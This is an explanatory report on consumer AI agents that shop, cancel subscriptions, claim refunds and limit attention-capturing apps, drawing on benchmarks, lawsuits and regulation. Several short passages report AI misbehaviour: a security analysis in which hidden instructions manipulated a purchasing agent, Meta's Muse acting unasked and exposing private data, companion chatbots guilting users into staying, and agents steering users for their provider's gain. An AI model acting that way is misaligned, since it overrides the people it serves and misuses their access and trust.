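In the test of Veer's blocking version, about 39% of attempts ended with the task unfinished but the dark pattern avoided, compared with 10% when Veer could repair the page. If the agent had asked the user for help in those cases, it would have interrupted roughly four tasks in ten with blocking and one in ten with repair. Every task in this test contained a dark pattern, so the rate should be lower in everyday shopping. These experiments measured only the agents, so it is unclear how many questions users would tolerate.

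A good question presents only the decision the user has to make. If the agent asks "Approve this purchase?", the user has to go back and inspect the whole order. The user can answer a more specific question in a few seconds: "With delivery, the flowers cost $33, which is $3 over your limit. Buy them, or look for a cheaper bouquet?" The agent's software should fill in the prices from the basket, since an agent that the shop has misled may also describe the order misleadingly. The software can save the answer as a standing rule, such as "always choose standard delivery".

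### Training agents on manipulative pages

The defences described so far leave the shopping model unchanged. Researchers have also begun to train models against manipulation. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to judge each click an agent proposes as useful, ineffective or deceptive. The agent makes only the clicks judged useful and tries something else when one is rejected.

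The evaluator was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and penalizes it for bad ones. A correct judgment earned a reward equal to the evaluator's stated confidence. The basic penalty for approving a deceptive click was ten times that for rejecting a useful one, because an unwanted purchase is worse than a short delay. With equal penalties, the evaluator approved 27.5% of deceptive clicks instead of 9.75%. In a second stage, another model turned the remaining mistakes into written lessons and added them to the evaluator's instructions.

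The clearest result is for UI-TARS, a small open model that clicked on deceptive elements in 23.5% of tasks. With an evaluator of the same size, this fell to 1.5%, while task success rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. A smaller evaluator stopped every deceptive click but reduced task success to 35.5%, so it was probably too cautious. The other two agents rarely clicked on deceptive elements even without the defence, mainly because most of their clicks hit nothing useful. Their large gains in task success are therefore weak evidence that the defence helped them resist manipulation.

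The test used static screenshots, and Zhang and colleagues note that it was less adversarial than DECEPTICON. The written lessons didn't transfer well by themselves. When Yang and colleagues tested them with GPT-5.6 Luna, the steering rate rose from 29.5% to 34.1% on sites with one dark pattern and from 54.4% to 64.7% on sites with several. They didn't test the trained evaluator, so their results don't show that the complete system fails on live pages.

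Training can also improve how an agent chooses products. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on examples from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They then let the smaller model shop for laptops and trained it on what the stronger one would have done at each point, including after mistakes. On other kinds of products, with the verification tool available, the share of best purchases rose from 4.2% to 22.9%, which is still a poor result for someone who wants a private agent on their own computer.

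### Buying through structured interfaces

Agentic commerce protocols let an agent exchange structured data with a shop instead of operating a web page designed for people. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) describes two of them. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, has standard operations for creating, retrieving, updating, completing and cancelling a checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, adds cryptographic signatures that record what the user authorised.

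*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains how AP2 handles a purchase when the user is away. The user first approves an open mandate, which sets limits and names the agent's digital key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that checkout. The software that verifies the purchase must confirm that the agent signed with the named key and that the order stays within the user's limits. A $55 order should fail under a $30 cap, even if the shop has persuaded the agent to approve it.

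This kind of exchange removes visual tricks such as a pale "No thanks" link or an oversized button. If the florist adds a vase to the order, it appears as a separate line with a price, which makes the basket check easier and more reliable.

Shops can still make false claims through these protocols, because a data field that gives the stock as three is no more trustworthy than a banner with the same message. They can also hide terms by omitting a renewal price or putting it in a linked document that the agent doesn't read. Somebody still decides which bouquets appear first, so sponsored placement and favourable ranking, which did the most harm to GPT-5.6 Sol in the tests by Li and colleagues, could both carry over to structured search results. The strongest models may therefore gain less from the protocols than earlier agents would have.

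Signatures don't show that the signed basket matches what the person asked for, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out. If a false claim leads the agent to choose the wrong $28 bouquet, AP2 will still produce a valid record of the purchase. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* cites a security analysis by Debi and colleagues in which hidden instructions manipulated an agent before it signed. Neither protocol specifies what a person needs to see before approving a purchase, so the quality of the confirmation depends on the agent's builder.

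The protocols also help only at shops that adopt them. In March 2026, the provider of one large AI assistant scaled back in-chat purchases and sent buyers back to merchants' own checkouts, so agents will still need defences against web pages for some time.

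## Cancelling subscriptions, claiming refunds and opting out for the user

A florist's weekly flower subscription takes one click to start but nine screens to cancel. This kind of obstruction works by using up people's time and patience. An AI agent seems well suited to cancelling because it can click through all nine screens, wait on hold for an hour and try again the next morning while the user does something else.

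In the DECEPTICON benchmark, obstruction steered agents about twice as often as it steered people, but it did little harm to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in the CAVEAT benchmark. Neither benchmark involved cancelling real people's accounts.

A patient agent can still fail by picking the wrong option. If it chooses correctly 97% of the time on each screen, and its mistakes are independent, it gets through all nine screens in 0.97⁹, or 76%, of attempts. If it notices each failure and starts again, it succeeds within three attempts almost 99% of the time. But starting again works only when the agent can undo the mistake. It loses a minute if it clicks a link back to the account page, but accepting "52 weeks at 20% off" may commit the user to another year of flowers.

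### The Amazon Prime maze

The best-documented example of an obstructive cancellation process is the one Amazon used for Prime, its paid membership, from 2016 to April 2023. According to Quartz, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that customers could join in one or two clicks but had to go through four pages, six clicks and 15 options to cancel. Amazon called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. Lesley Fair wrote that the pages offered a discounted price, a way to turn off automatic renewal, and an option to keep the membership.

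Prime cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, its cancellation process, according to internal documents described by Vice. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. The FTC alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected simpler versions because they would hurt the company's profits, MediaPost reported.

The original process was difficult because most of its options did not lead to cancellation. Six clicks are not many for a person or an agent, and the revised process still took five on a computer and six on a phone, so the number of clicks is a poor measure of obstruction.

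The sign-up process would also have tested a shopping agent. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes one version of the phone checkout in which a free trial of Prime appeared in the basket at $0.00. The customer had to change the quantity from 1 to 0 to remove it. An agent that only added up prices would have left the trial in the basket.

In a later version, tapping a yellow button for free two-day delivery started the trial before the customer placed the order. The final page announced the trial but showed no price for Prime and no way to remove it. A basket check would have come too late, so an agent should also look for new subscriptions after each purchase and cancel any the user did not request.

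Amazon settled the case in September 2025 for $2.5 billion. The FTC said $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million consumers, about $43 each on average. Amazon must give customers a clear button to decline Prime and let them cancel by the method they used to join. Cancelling must not be difficult, costly or time-consuming. The company said it only had to maintain its existing process, according to Sally Ho of the Associated Press.

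### One cancellation, step by step

Suppose a user pays $25 a week for flowers and tells an agent, "Cancel the subscription today. Don't accept a pause, a discount or another plan." The table shows what the agent has to do.

| Step | How the agent can help | Where it may have to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the account page | Searches emails and card statements for the company that takes the payments | The user signed up with an email address the agent can't access |
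| Refuse retention offers | Rejects the half-price month and the "pause" | The florist adds a condition the instructions don't cover |
| Pass identity checks | Signs in with a saved password | The florist texts a code or asks for a fingerprint |
| Obtain proof | Saves the confirmation, its number and the end date | The florist doesn't send a confirmation |
| Watch the next bill | Compares later charges with the end date | The bank wants to hear from the cardholder about a disputed charge |

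Agents are already good candidates for the first step, finding subscriptions, because people who pay for one too long have often forgotten it. PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) describes agents that read the user's inbox and card statements and let the user cancel a forgotten renewal with one word. Sometimes the statement names an app store instead of the merchant, and the agent has to cancel through the app store.

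This access also creates risks. In November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* described Muse, the personal agent that Meta had launched two months earlier, acting without being asked. Employees worried that it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. An agent that only cancels subscriptions needs much less access than one that also sends emails and shops, so users can reduce the risk by granting permissions one task at a time.

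An agent can easily refuse retention offers if the user has told it to reject them all. But some users would gladly keep a flower subscription if offered it for $15 a week. They can tell the agent to accept that price if there is no minimum term, or to cancel first and report the offer afterwards. The agent also has to distinguish cancelling from pausing, since the company will start charging again when a pause ends.

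One-time codes are harder to delegate because they are meant to check that the account holder is present. The simplest solution is for the agent to ask the user for the code when the site requests it. Codes often expire within minutes, so the agent should reach this step when the user is available. Giving the agent permanent access to the user's text messages would avoid the interruption, but would also let it pass the same check at the user's bank.

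Proof of cancellation matters if a company later denies that the user cancelled, and some services sell little more than this proof. Postbye's *Cancel Use AI in 2 minutes* (2026) offers to send a signed letter by certified mail to end a subscription to the service Use AI and request a refund for unused months. The same page explains that customers can cancel online by signing in, choosing "Cancel subscription" and confirming. The letter may help in a dispute, but most people could save the online confirmation for free.

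The last step is to check the next card statement for another $25 charge. If one appears after the end date, the agent can send the florist the cancellation confirmation and ask for a refund, then prepare a dispute for the user to submit to the bank. Blocking the card is a poor substitute for cancelling because the florist may still claim that the user owes the money.

### When the company wants a phone call

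Many agents can now phone a business. In November 2026, Meta made this available to all paying Muse subscribers in the United States, whose plans start at $20 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). Google offers a similar feature on some Pixel phones. It calls from the user's own number, shows a live transcript and lets the user take over, which is useful when the company asks a security question.

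The most informative figures on success come from internal Meta posts described in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. In September 2026, Meta tested having human contractors place some of the calls that users had given to Muse. An executive wrote that in some tests, humans could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage" for the AI. These figures cover calls in general, such as those to book haircuts or check stock. Cancelling a subscription is probably harder, because the company doesn't want to lose the customer.

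Some companies refuse to talk to an AI agent. One Meta employee asked Muse to call an insurer and reported that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI". A human caller avoids this, but a stranger in a call centre then learns why the user is calling and perhaps their account details. Meta withdrew a test that used human callers after employees complained, and admitted that it should have disclosed this properly.

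Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about third parties. Someone who can cancel a stranger's phone contract or insurance by claiming to act for them can do serious damage. *Building Consumer Agency*, from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, acknowledges that agents create privacy, security, reputational and logistical problems for businesses. A signed authorisation, or a quick confirmation from the account holder, would remove much of the risk. Refusing every agent also keeps subscribers paying, and platforms can enforce a refusal by legal means, which a later section covers.

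### What existing services have achieved

Subscription-cancelling apps predate today's AI agents. Rocket Money, a budgeting app, finds recurring charges in users' bank data and cancels some of them on request. In August 2026 it launched Rowan, an AI agent that texts users when it finds a possible saving and then acts on it, according to PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026). It is unclear how often Rowan's cancellations succeed, or how many of them users could have done themselves in a minute.

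A useful success rate would count a subscription as cancelled only if the charges stopped. Suppose an app handles 100 requests. It tells users it has cancelled 90 of the subscriptions, companies confirm 80 cancellations, and charges stop for 75. The developer could truthfully advertise 90 completed requests, but the success rate would be 75%. The developer should also report how many subscriptions users cancelled by mistake, because cancelling an old phone plan can mean losing the number or a price that is no longer available.

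Consumer Reports' app Permission Slip asks companies chosen by the user to delete the user's data or stop selling it. The app relies on Californian privacy law, which lets residents appoint an "authorized agent" to make such requests. Companies can ask the agent for the user's signed permission and, before deleting data, can ask the user to confirm their identity directly. The law gives the agent a recognised role that it usually lacks when cancelling a subscription.

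The number of requests Permission Slip sends would be a poor measure of what it achieves, because users can't easily check whether a company deleted their data. Some requests may also never reach the company. In Sun and colleagues' data-broker audit, the web agent failed to complete about a fifth of its visits.

DoNotPay began in 2015 as a chatbot that helped people contest parking tickets. Its founder, Joshua Browder, said the following year that it had overturned 160,000 of 250,000 tickets. The company later added subscription cancellations and refunds, and advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The case concerned its legal services, so it isn't evidence of how well the cancellations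 worked.

An app that promises to save money can also be hard to leave. In October 2026, the FTC began sending more than $15.8 million to customers of Cleo AI, a cash-advance app, over deceptive claims and subscriptions that were hard to cancel, Newsroom America reported. An app's fee can also exceed what it saves. Someone who pays $20 a month for Muse to cancel one $15 subscription is worse off until they cancel Muse too.

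### Claiming refunds

Refunds are a promising use for agents because many people never claim small amounts. In *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), FTC staff found that only 9% of eligible people filed a claim in the median consumer settlement they studied. An agent can find the notice in the user's inbox, fill in the form and track the deadline.

The Amazon settlement shows where an agent that claims refunds can help. Customers who joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in a year were due an automatic refund of their fees, up to $51. Those who used up to ten had to submit a claim, according to Retail Insight Network. This second group included people who had tried to cancel but kept Prime, sometimes after accepting an offer to stay.

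An agent could find old receipts and messages to support such a claim, but it often can't know whether the user meant to join Prime. It should ask the user, since a false statement on a claim form could get them into trouble. An automatic refund doesn't require the user to state their intent, and it also reaches people who have no agent.

### What US law requires

The United States has no general federal rule requiring that cancelling be as easy as signing up. The FTC adopted such a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had not done a required preliminary analysis. The FTC formally restored the previous rule in February 2026, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*. That rule dates from 1973 and covers only prenotification plans, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches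 Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains. In these plans, such as traditional book clubs, the seller announces each item and sends it unless the customer declines.

In March 2026, the FTC began again with a notice that contained no draft rule, and it asked whether a new rule was necessary, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026), a law blog. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told Congress in 2025 that the agency protects consumers best by taking companies to court, according to Steptoe (2026). The FTC can still sue under its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices and under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which was also the basis of the Amazon case, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

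Some local rules go further. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, according to TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026). If companies comply, people who subscribed online no longer have to cancel by phone, which removes one of the main obstacles for agents.

Germany's rule is even more convenient for an agent because it leaves little to negotiate. Since July 2022, section 312k of the German Civil Code has required websites where consumers can take out subscriptions to provide a standard cancellation button and immediately confirm the cancellation electronically.

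### When the company uses an agent too

A company can also automate its side of the conversation. Firms such as Churnkey already sell software that chooses a retention offer for each departing subscriber, and a language model can turn those offers into a conversation. This reduces the advantage of the user's agent. A 20-minute call with an employee who costs $30 an hour costs the company $10, which gives it a reason to stop trying to keep the subscriber, whereas a chatbot can continue for almost nothing.

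A retention chatbot can also adapt its arguments to the customer, much like the tailored pop-ups that Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked on every time. It might use how long the user has subscribed, which flowers they liked and which offer persuaded similar customers. There are no good public measurements of how users' agents fare against such chatbots.

When a company's chatbot resists a cancellation request, the user's agent can refuse two offers and then, instead of arguing, send a dated written notice if the contract or the law allows one. Ordinary program code should stop the agent from accepting any offer the user hasn't authorised, so that a persuasive chatbot can't get it to extend the subscription. The agent should also save the transcript, which could show a regulator that the chatbot kept changing the subject.

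Bargaining for a lower price is harder because the agent has to avoid revealing the most the user would pay. Suppose the user would stay for $18 a week and the florist would accept $15. If the florist's chatbot asks what price would change the user's mind and the agent answers "$18", the user pays $3 a week more than necessary. The agent can avoid this by declining to name a price and asking for the florist's best offer, without falsely claiming that another florist charges less.

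## Limiting services built to hold attention

An agent can confirm a cancellation by checking the next card statement, but it has no such test for attention capture, because the user also wants to use the service. Suppose someone opens a social network at 10:00 p.m. to see a friend's wedding photos and puts the phone down at 10:50. They enjoy some of the videos they watch, but the next morning they wish they had gone to bed at 10:15.

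The agent has to limit how much someone uses the app, and the right amount differs between people and between evenings. It has no single bad click to prevent, and blocking the whole app would have blocked the wedding photos too. It also can't take over the task, because the user wanted to look at the photos.

### How much use people would rather avoid

Economists say that people have a self-control problem when they choose more of something in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. If someone decides at breakfast to spend 30 minutes on social media that evening but spends 50, and nothing relevant changed during the day, the problem amounts to 20 minutes. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) write that social media and smartphones are among the activities for which people most often report such problems.

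*Digital Addiction* (2022), an earlier experiment by the same three economists, recorded how long about 2,000 American adults with Android phones used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers in spring 2020. The average was 153 minutes a day. For three weeks, the economists paid a randomly chosen group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for three weeks and 12 minutes less for the next three, which suggests that part of the use is habit.

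People in another randomly assigned group could set their own daily limit for each app, without being paid to do so. Over 12 weeks, they used the apps 22 minutes (16%) less per day. People without a self-control problem have no reason to restrict their own future choices, so this reduction is evidence that the problem exists.

To estimate its size, the economists needed a model. In a simplified version, *u*(*x*) is the value that people place on *x* hours of use when they think ahead. In the moment, they act as if they were maximising

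*u*(*x*) + *γx*

where *γ* is the temptation, in dollars per hour. It works like a subsidy on every hour of use. The payments give a rough scale, because $2.50 an hour removed 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes per dollar. The limits therefore did about as much as charging people $1 an hour. But removing the temptation permanently would do more than that, since today's use strengthens tomorrow's habit and people don't fully foresee their own lapses. With both effects in the model, self-control problems account for 31% of use, or about 48 minutes a day.

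This is probably the best estimate available, but it depends on the model, and the participants were volunteers recruited through social media advertisements during the first months of the pandemic. It also predates the spread of short-video feeds to most large networks. The participants don't seem to have lost much by cutting down. According to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), they said they were less likely to lose sleep because of their phones or to use them to procrastinate.

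If the estimate is right, the simple limits removed 22 of the 48 minutes of unwanted use. A better tool would have to remove the other 26 without reducing the roughly 105 minutes that people wanted.

### Removing features and adding a pause

Some features keep a session going when it would otherwise end. Autoplay starts a timer when an episode ends and plays the next one unless the viewer intervenes. If an agent turns autoplay off or cancels the timer, the viewer has to choose the next episode, which gives them a moment to stop. In a browser, the agent can also edit the page to remove a column of recommended videos or a whole news feed.

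In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Brennan Schaffner and colleagues had some of their 76 participants switch autoplay off. Those participants watched about 21 minutes less a day. That is close to the reduction from the self-set limits, and switching autoplay off took only a few seconds. But the experiment was short, and the effect may fade as viewers get used to pressing "Next episode".

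Ulrik Lyngs and colleagues (2020) tested a larger change with 58 university students. For two weeks, a browser extension removed the Facebook news feed for one group, reminded a second group of what they had come to do, and changed only the background colour for a third group. Removing the feed and showing reminders both helped students stay on task. But many found the reminders annoying, and some of those without a feed worried about missing something. Without a feed, the person who came for wedding photos could miss them.

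An agent can also intervene before the user starts using an app. When a user taps Instagram, the app one sec shows a full-screen breathing exercise for a few seconds, then asks whether they still want to open Instagram. The delay interrupts people who reach for an app without having decided to, and barely inconveniences everyone else.

In *Directing Smartphone Use Through the Self-Nudge App one sec* (2023), David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 users for six weeks. After the pause that one sec imposes, people gave up on 36% of their attempts to open an app. They also made 37% fewer attempts in the sixth week than in the first. Together, the two changes reduced actual openings by 57%.

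This large reduction probably overstates what the app would do for most people. The participants had chosen to use one sec, there was no control group, and Riedel developed the app. The study also measured how often people opened apps, and someone who opens Instagram half as often may stay longer each time.

A second experiment, with 500 people, tested the parts of the pause separately. Offering a way out worked best and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to reflect had no measurable effect. As with the warnings in the *AI Watchdog* experiment, interrupting people seems to help more than encouraging them to think.

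### Time limits

A limit lets people use a service freely until they reach an amount they set earlier. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people couldn't raise that day's limit on impulse. Only some participants could postpone the limit, and they had to wait first. The reduction in use lasted throughout the 12 weeks, which is longer than most trials of such tools run.

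Limits that a platform sets itself can be much weaker. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they could enter a passcode and continue. In 2024, NPR reported that average daily use in TikTok's tests fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents in a Kentucky lawsuit. Unlike the people in the experiment, these teenagers had not chosen the limit, and they could remove it in seconds. A company that earns money from viewing time also has little reason to make the limit more effective.

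None of these tools needs a language model. A model could help by judging what the user is doing, so that the agent interrupts an hour of random clips but not an hour-long lesson on repairing a bicycle. A similar system, *MindShift* (Wu and colleagues, 2024), used a language model to write messages suited to people's mood, surroundings and goals when they overused their phones. In a five-week trial with 25 people, this reduced phone time by roughly 7% to 10% compared with simpler versions. The trial was small and the gain was modest, so the case for tailored interruptions over plain ones is still weak.

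### Re-ranking the feed or replacing it

An agent can also reorder the posts in a feed. A browser extension intercepts the posts before they appear, a language model scores each one, and the extension moves them up or down accordingly. The user could ask for friends' posts first and strangers' videos last, which a keyword rule would handle badly.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X used an extension for ten days. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as support for undemocratic practices or for violence against opponents. The extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and showed more of them to others.

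Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts made the ratings about two points warmer, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The researchers compare this with roughly three years of change in American attitudes. The experiment shows that an outside tool can re-rank a real feed without the platform's help and that the new order can affect users. But it tested political hostility rather than time spent, so it doesn't show whether re-ranking would reduce the time people spend on a feed. Re-ranking might even increase that time, since some people may stay longer in a more pleasant feed.

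Andrew Guess and colleagues did measure time in a larger experiment with Meta. For three months around the 2020 election, they gave more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users either the usual feed or one with the newest posts first. Their published comparisons with typical users imply that the chronological group spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. That group also saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Chronological order can therefore save time but make the feed worse in another respect, which is a reason to let a language model apply several criteria at once. Nobody seems to have measured how such a ranking affects time spent.

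An agent could also read the feed for the user and write a digest. At 7 pm, the user would get a short message saying that Maya has posted wedding photos, a cousin is moving to Leeds and the florist is closed on Monday, with a link to each post. The digest has an end, and the user never sees the recommended videos. This approach is the closest to a shopping agent taking over the checkout.

No published trial of agent-written digests appears to have measured time spent. The nearest evidence comes from a two-week experiment by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019), in which 237 people received their phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who got them in three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive and more in control, while those who got none felt more anxious and feared missing out. By analogy, a digest that arrives at fixed times should work better than cutting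 people off, although the study measured how people felt and a digest replaces much more than notifications.

Digests can be wrong. In early 2025, Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications after some described events that had never happened. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and a link to the original post makes them easier to catch. Digests also can't replace posts that people want to see for themselves, such as a friend's photos.

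### Whose judgment the agent should follow

The agent can follow the rule the user set in advance, what the user wants now, or what the user is likely to think tomorrow. Suppose the user sets a limit of 30 minutes a day on Sunday. The table shows three evenings on which these standards conflict.

| Evening | Sunday's rule | Wish at the time | View the next morning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strangers' videos, past the limit | Stop | Continue | Should have stopped |
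| Messages from a sister in hospital, past the limit | Stop | Continue | Glad to have continued |
| 25 minutes of celebrity gossip | Allow | Continue | Wasted the time |

An agent that followed the user's present wishes would not protect them from the service's design, because they wanted to continue on all three evenings. The advance rule works well on the first evening but fails on the second, when the user knew something they hadn't known on Sunday. Going by regret gives the best answer in all three cases, but the user feels it only afterwards, so the agent has to predict it. If the agent wrongly predicts regret, it overrules the user to prevent a feeling they would not have had.

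Regret can also mislead, since people may say they regret watching videos because they think they ought to read more, while having no real wish to change. Regret about something specific is more informative. In a week-long study of 29 people, Hyunsung Cho and colleagues (2021) compared regret across app features and found that people particularly regretted getting drawn away from their original purpose by recommended posts. An agent that learned this about its user could hide the recommendations and still let messages through, including the sister's on the second evening.

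A sensible arrangement is for the agent to follow the rule the user set in advance, allow exceptions that take some effort, and use the user's later regret only to suggest new rules for the user to approve. The user could tighten a limit immediately but loosen it only from the next day, with a ten-minute extension available after a short wait. Once a week, the agent could report, for example, that the user spent 35 of Tuesday's 50 minutes on recommended videos, and ask whether that was too much.

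Some people will object that this is paternalism, because adults are entitled to waste an evening and a program that locks them out of an app for their own good treats them like children. The think tank ITIF (2026) makes a related argument against the EU's proposed rules. It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that calling use "excessive" assumes what has to be proved, since books and television are engaging too.

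An agent that enforces a 30-minute limit on a service doesn't need a theory of addiction or a medical definition of excess, because the user chose the limit. Economists call this a commitment device, an arrangement by which people restrict their own later options. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) studied one at a Philippine bank, which offered customers an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount of their choice. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% of those who received the offer accepted it. After a year, average savings had grown by about 80 percentage points more among customers who received the offer than in a control group. Because customers set the terms of the lock, the bank could enforce it without imposing its own view of how much they should save.

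This reply covers only limits that users choose for themselves. It doesn't justify an agent that turns on a limit by default, or one that secretly makes a feed duller because it predicts the user will regret using it. It also doesn't explain why a user's wishes on Sunday should override the same user's wishes on Tuesday. The effort-based exception is a compromise, because a user who cares enough to wait can always get in. In the one sec study, even a few seconds' wait made many people reconsider.

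People feel pressure to use these services partly because others use them, and a personal rule can't remove that pressure. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed. They would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. An agent can help one student stay away, but the student will still miss what the others are talking about.

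### Where the tools fail

People use social networks mostly through phone apps, which are as hard for an agent to alter as shopping apps. Pauses and time limits still work in these apps, but the agent usually can't remove the recommended videos from Instagram or reorder its posts. It can open the network's website in a browser instead if the platform allows this, but some platforms have gone to court to prevent it.

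Even in a browser, the agent sees only the posts that the platform sends. If a network picks 40 posts out of 1,500 candidates and leaves out Maya's photos, the agent can't bring them to the top by re-ranking the feed. It could visit Maya's page directly, but it would need a reason to look there. It also can't see the platform's predictions of what will hold the user's attention, so it has to guess from the content which posts are likely to keep someone scrolling.

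Users also switch the tools off. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to install an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks. As a group, they reported better wellbeing and did better on a test of attention. But only about a quarter kept the block active for at least ten of the 14 days, even though they had all signed up for the study. A less drastic tool would presumably keep more users but have a smaller effect.

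Geza Kovacs and colleagues found a slower kind of decline among more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a browser extension that offers easy and difficult ways to limit time online. People usually began with difficult ones and gradually moved to easier ones. Many declined to save the easier setting as their preference because they expected to return to the harder one soon. In an earlier HabitLab study, any single measure became less effective as people learned to ignore it. Varying the measures helped, but more people then uninstalled the extension. An agent faces the same trade-off between keeping its measures effective and keeping people from uninstalling it.

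Companion chatbots are harder still to limit because the conversation itself holds the user's attention, and there is no feed to reorder or autoplay to switch off. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,200 goodbyes that users had sent to six popular companion apps. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot tried to delay the user, for example by making them feel guilty or by hinting that it had something to show them. In experiments, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

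An agent could easily recognise a guilt-inducing farewell, but slower effects are harder to detect. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes an AI companion that remembers a lonely child's previous day, says it missed them and invites them to come back. Each message is harmless on its own, but the dependency develops over weeks. To detect it, an agent would have to read months of someone's most private conversations. A user might reasonably prefer a time limit, which needs no access to the messages.

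A personal agent can also become a companion that holds the user's attention. It talks to the user every day, remembers what they said and may come from a company that benefits from longer conversations. People who ask it to keep other services from taking up their evenings could end up spending that time talking to the agent instead.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, would require services to do some of this limiting themselves. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

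Stanciuc explains that Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would let users disable features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. The features include autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and misleading push notifications, and the Commission could add others later. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that the article also covers certain interactions with AI. *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a report on the draft from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, describes these as interactions with systems that simulate relationships to prolong use. If the final law keeps that wording, adults could switch off some of the features that make companion chatbots hard to leave.

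The rules would be stricter for children. The KIDS Act would ban addictive features for them outright, according to Stroebele Romero. It would also bar companion chatbots that minors can use from simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. By default, these chatbots couldn't reuse what a child had told them in earlier conversations. Roeingh points out that this memory can also protect children, since a chatbot that doesn't retain a mention of suicidal thoughts lacks vital context the next day. The proposal makes an exception for safety.

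The main dispute is over default settings for adults. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) argued that features that encourage people to spend time or money should be off unless the user turns them on. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered this and rejected it, partly because of the effect on business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% had favoured an opt-in.

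The default matters because the people who most need the switch may be the least likely to use it. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment were partly unaware of their own self-control problems, and someone who doesn't expect to lose an hour has no reason to search the settings. But a default of "off" would remove features that many adults enjoy, such as autoplay while they cook, until they found the switch to turn them back on.

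The Commission wants the switch to be highly visible. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in the European Parliament, fears that it will become another "stupid cookie banner", with every service asking which addictive features the user accepts. Someone who uses 12 services with five such features each would face 60 choices. An agent could ask once, set all 60 switches and check after each update that they hadn't changed. This would be more reliable if the phone or browser sent a standard signal to every service than if the agent had to search each app's menus.

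Switches that turn off autoplay and endless scrolling would still leave much for tools to do, such as setting a limit for the evening, putting Maya's photos first or noticing that the user has begun to regret the gossip. Engagement ranking is also harder to switch off than a streak, because a service has to put posts in some order. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that isn't based on profiling, and an agent can select it. That option may still show too much of what the user wants to avoid, and in a phone app the agent can't re-rank the posts.

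## Keeping the agent loyal to its user

A florist's page can mislead an honest agent into buying the wrong bouquet. But if the agent buys it because the florist pays the agent's provider, the agent itself is the source of the manipulation, and a better dark-pattern detector won't help. The user would also struggle to notice, because the agent chose which florists to visit and wrote the summary of what it found.

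The cause is a conflict of interest, meaning that the agent's provider gains if the agent favours someone other than its user. Almost every potential provider has such a conflict.

| Supplier | Usual income | What it could gain by steering the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer | Its own sales | Customers who never see a competitor's price |
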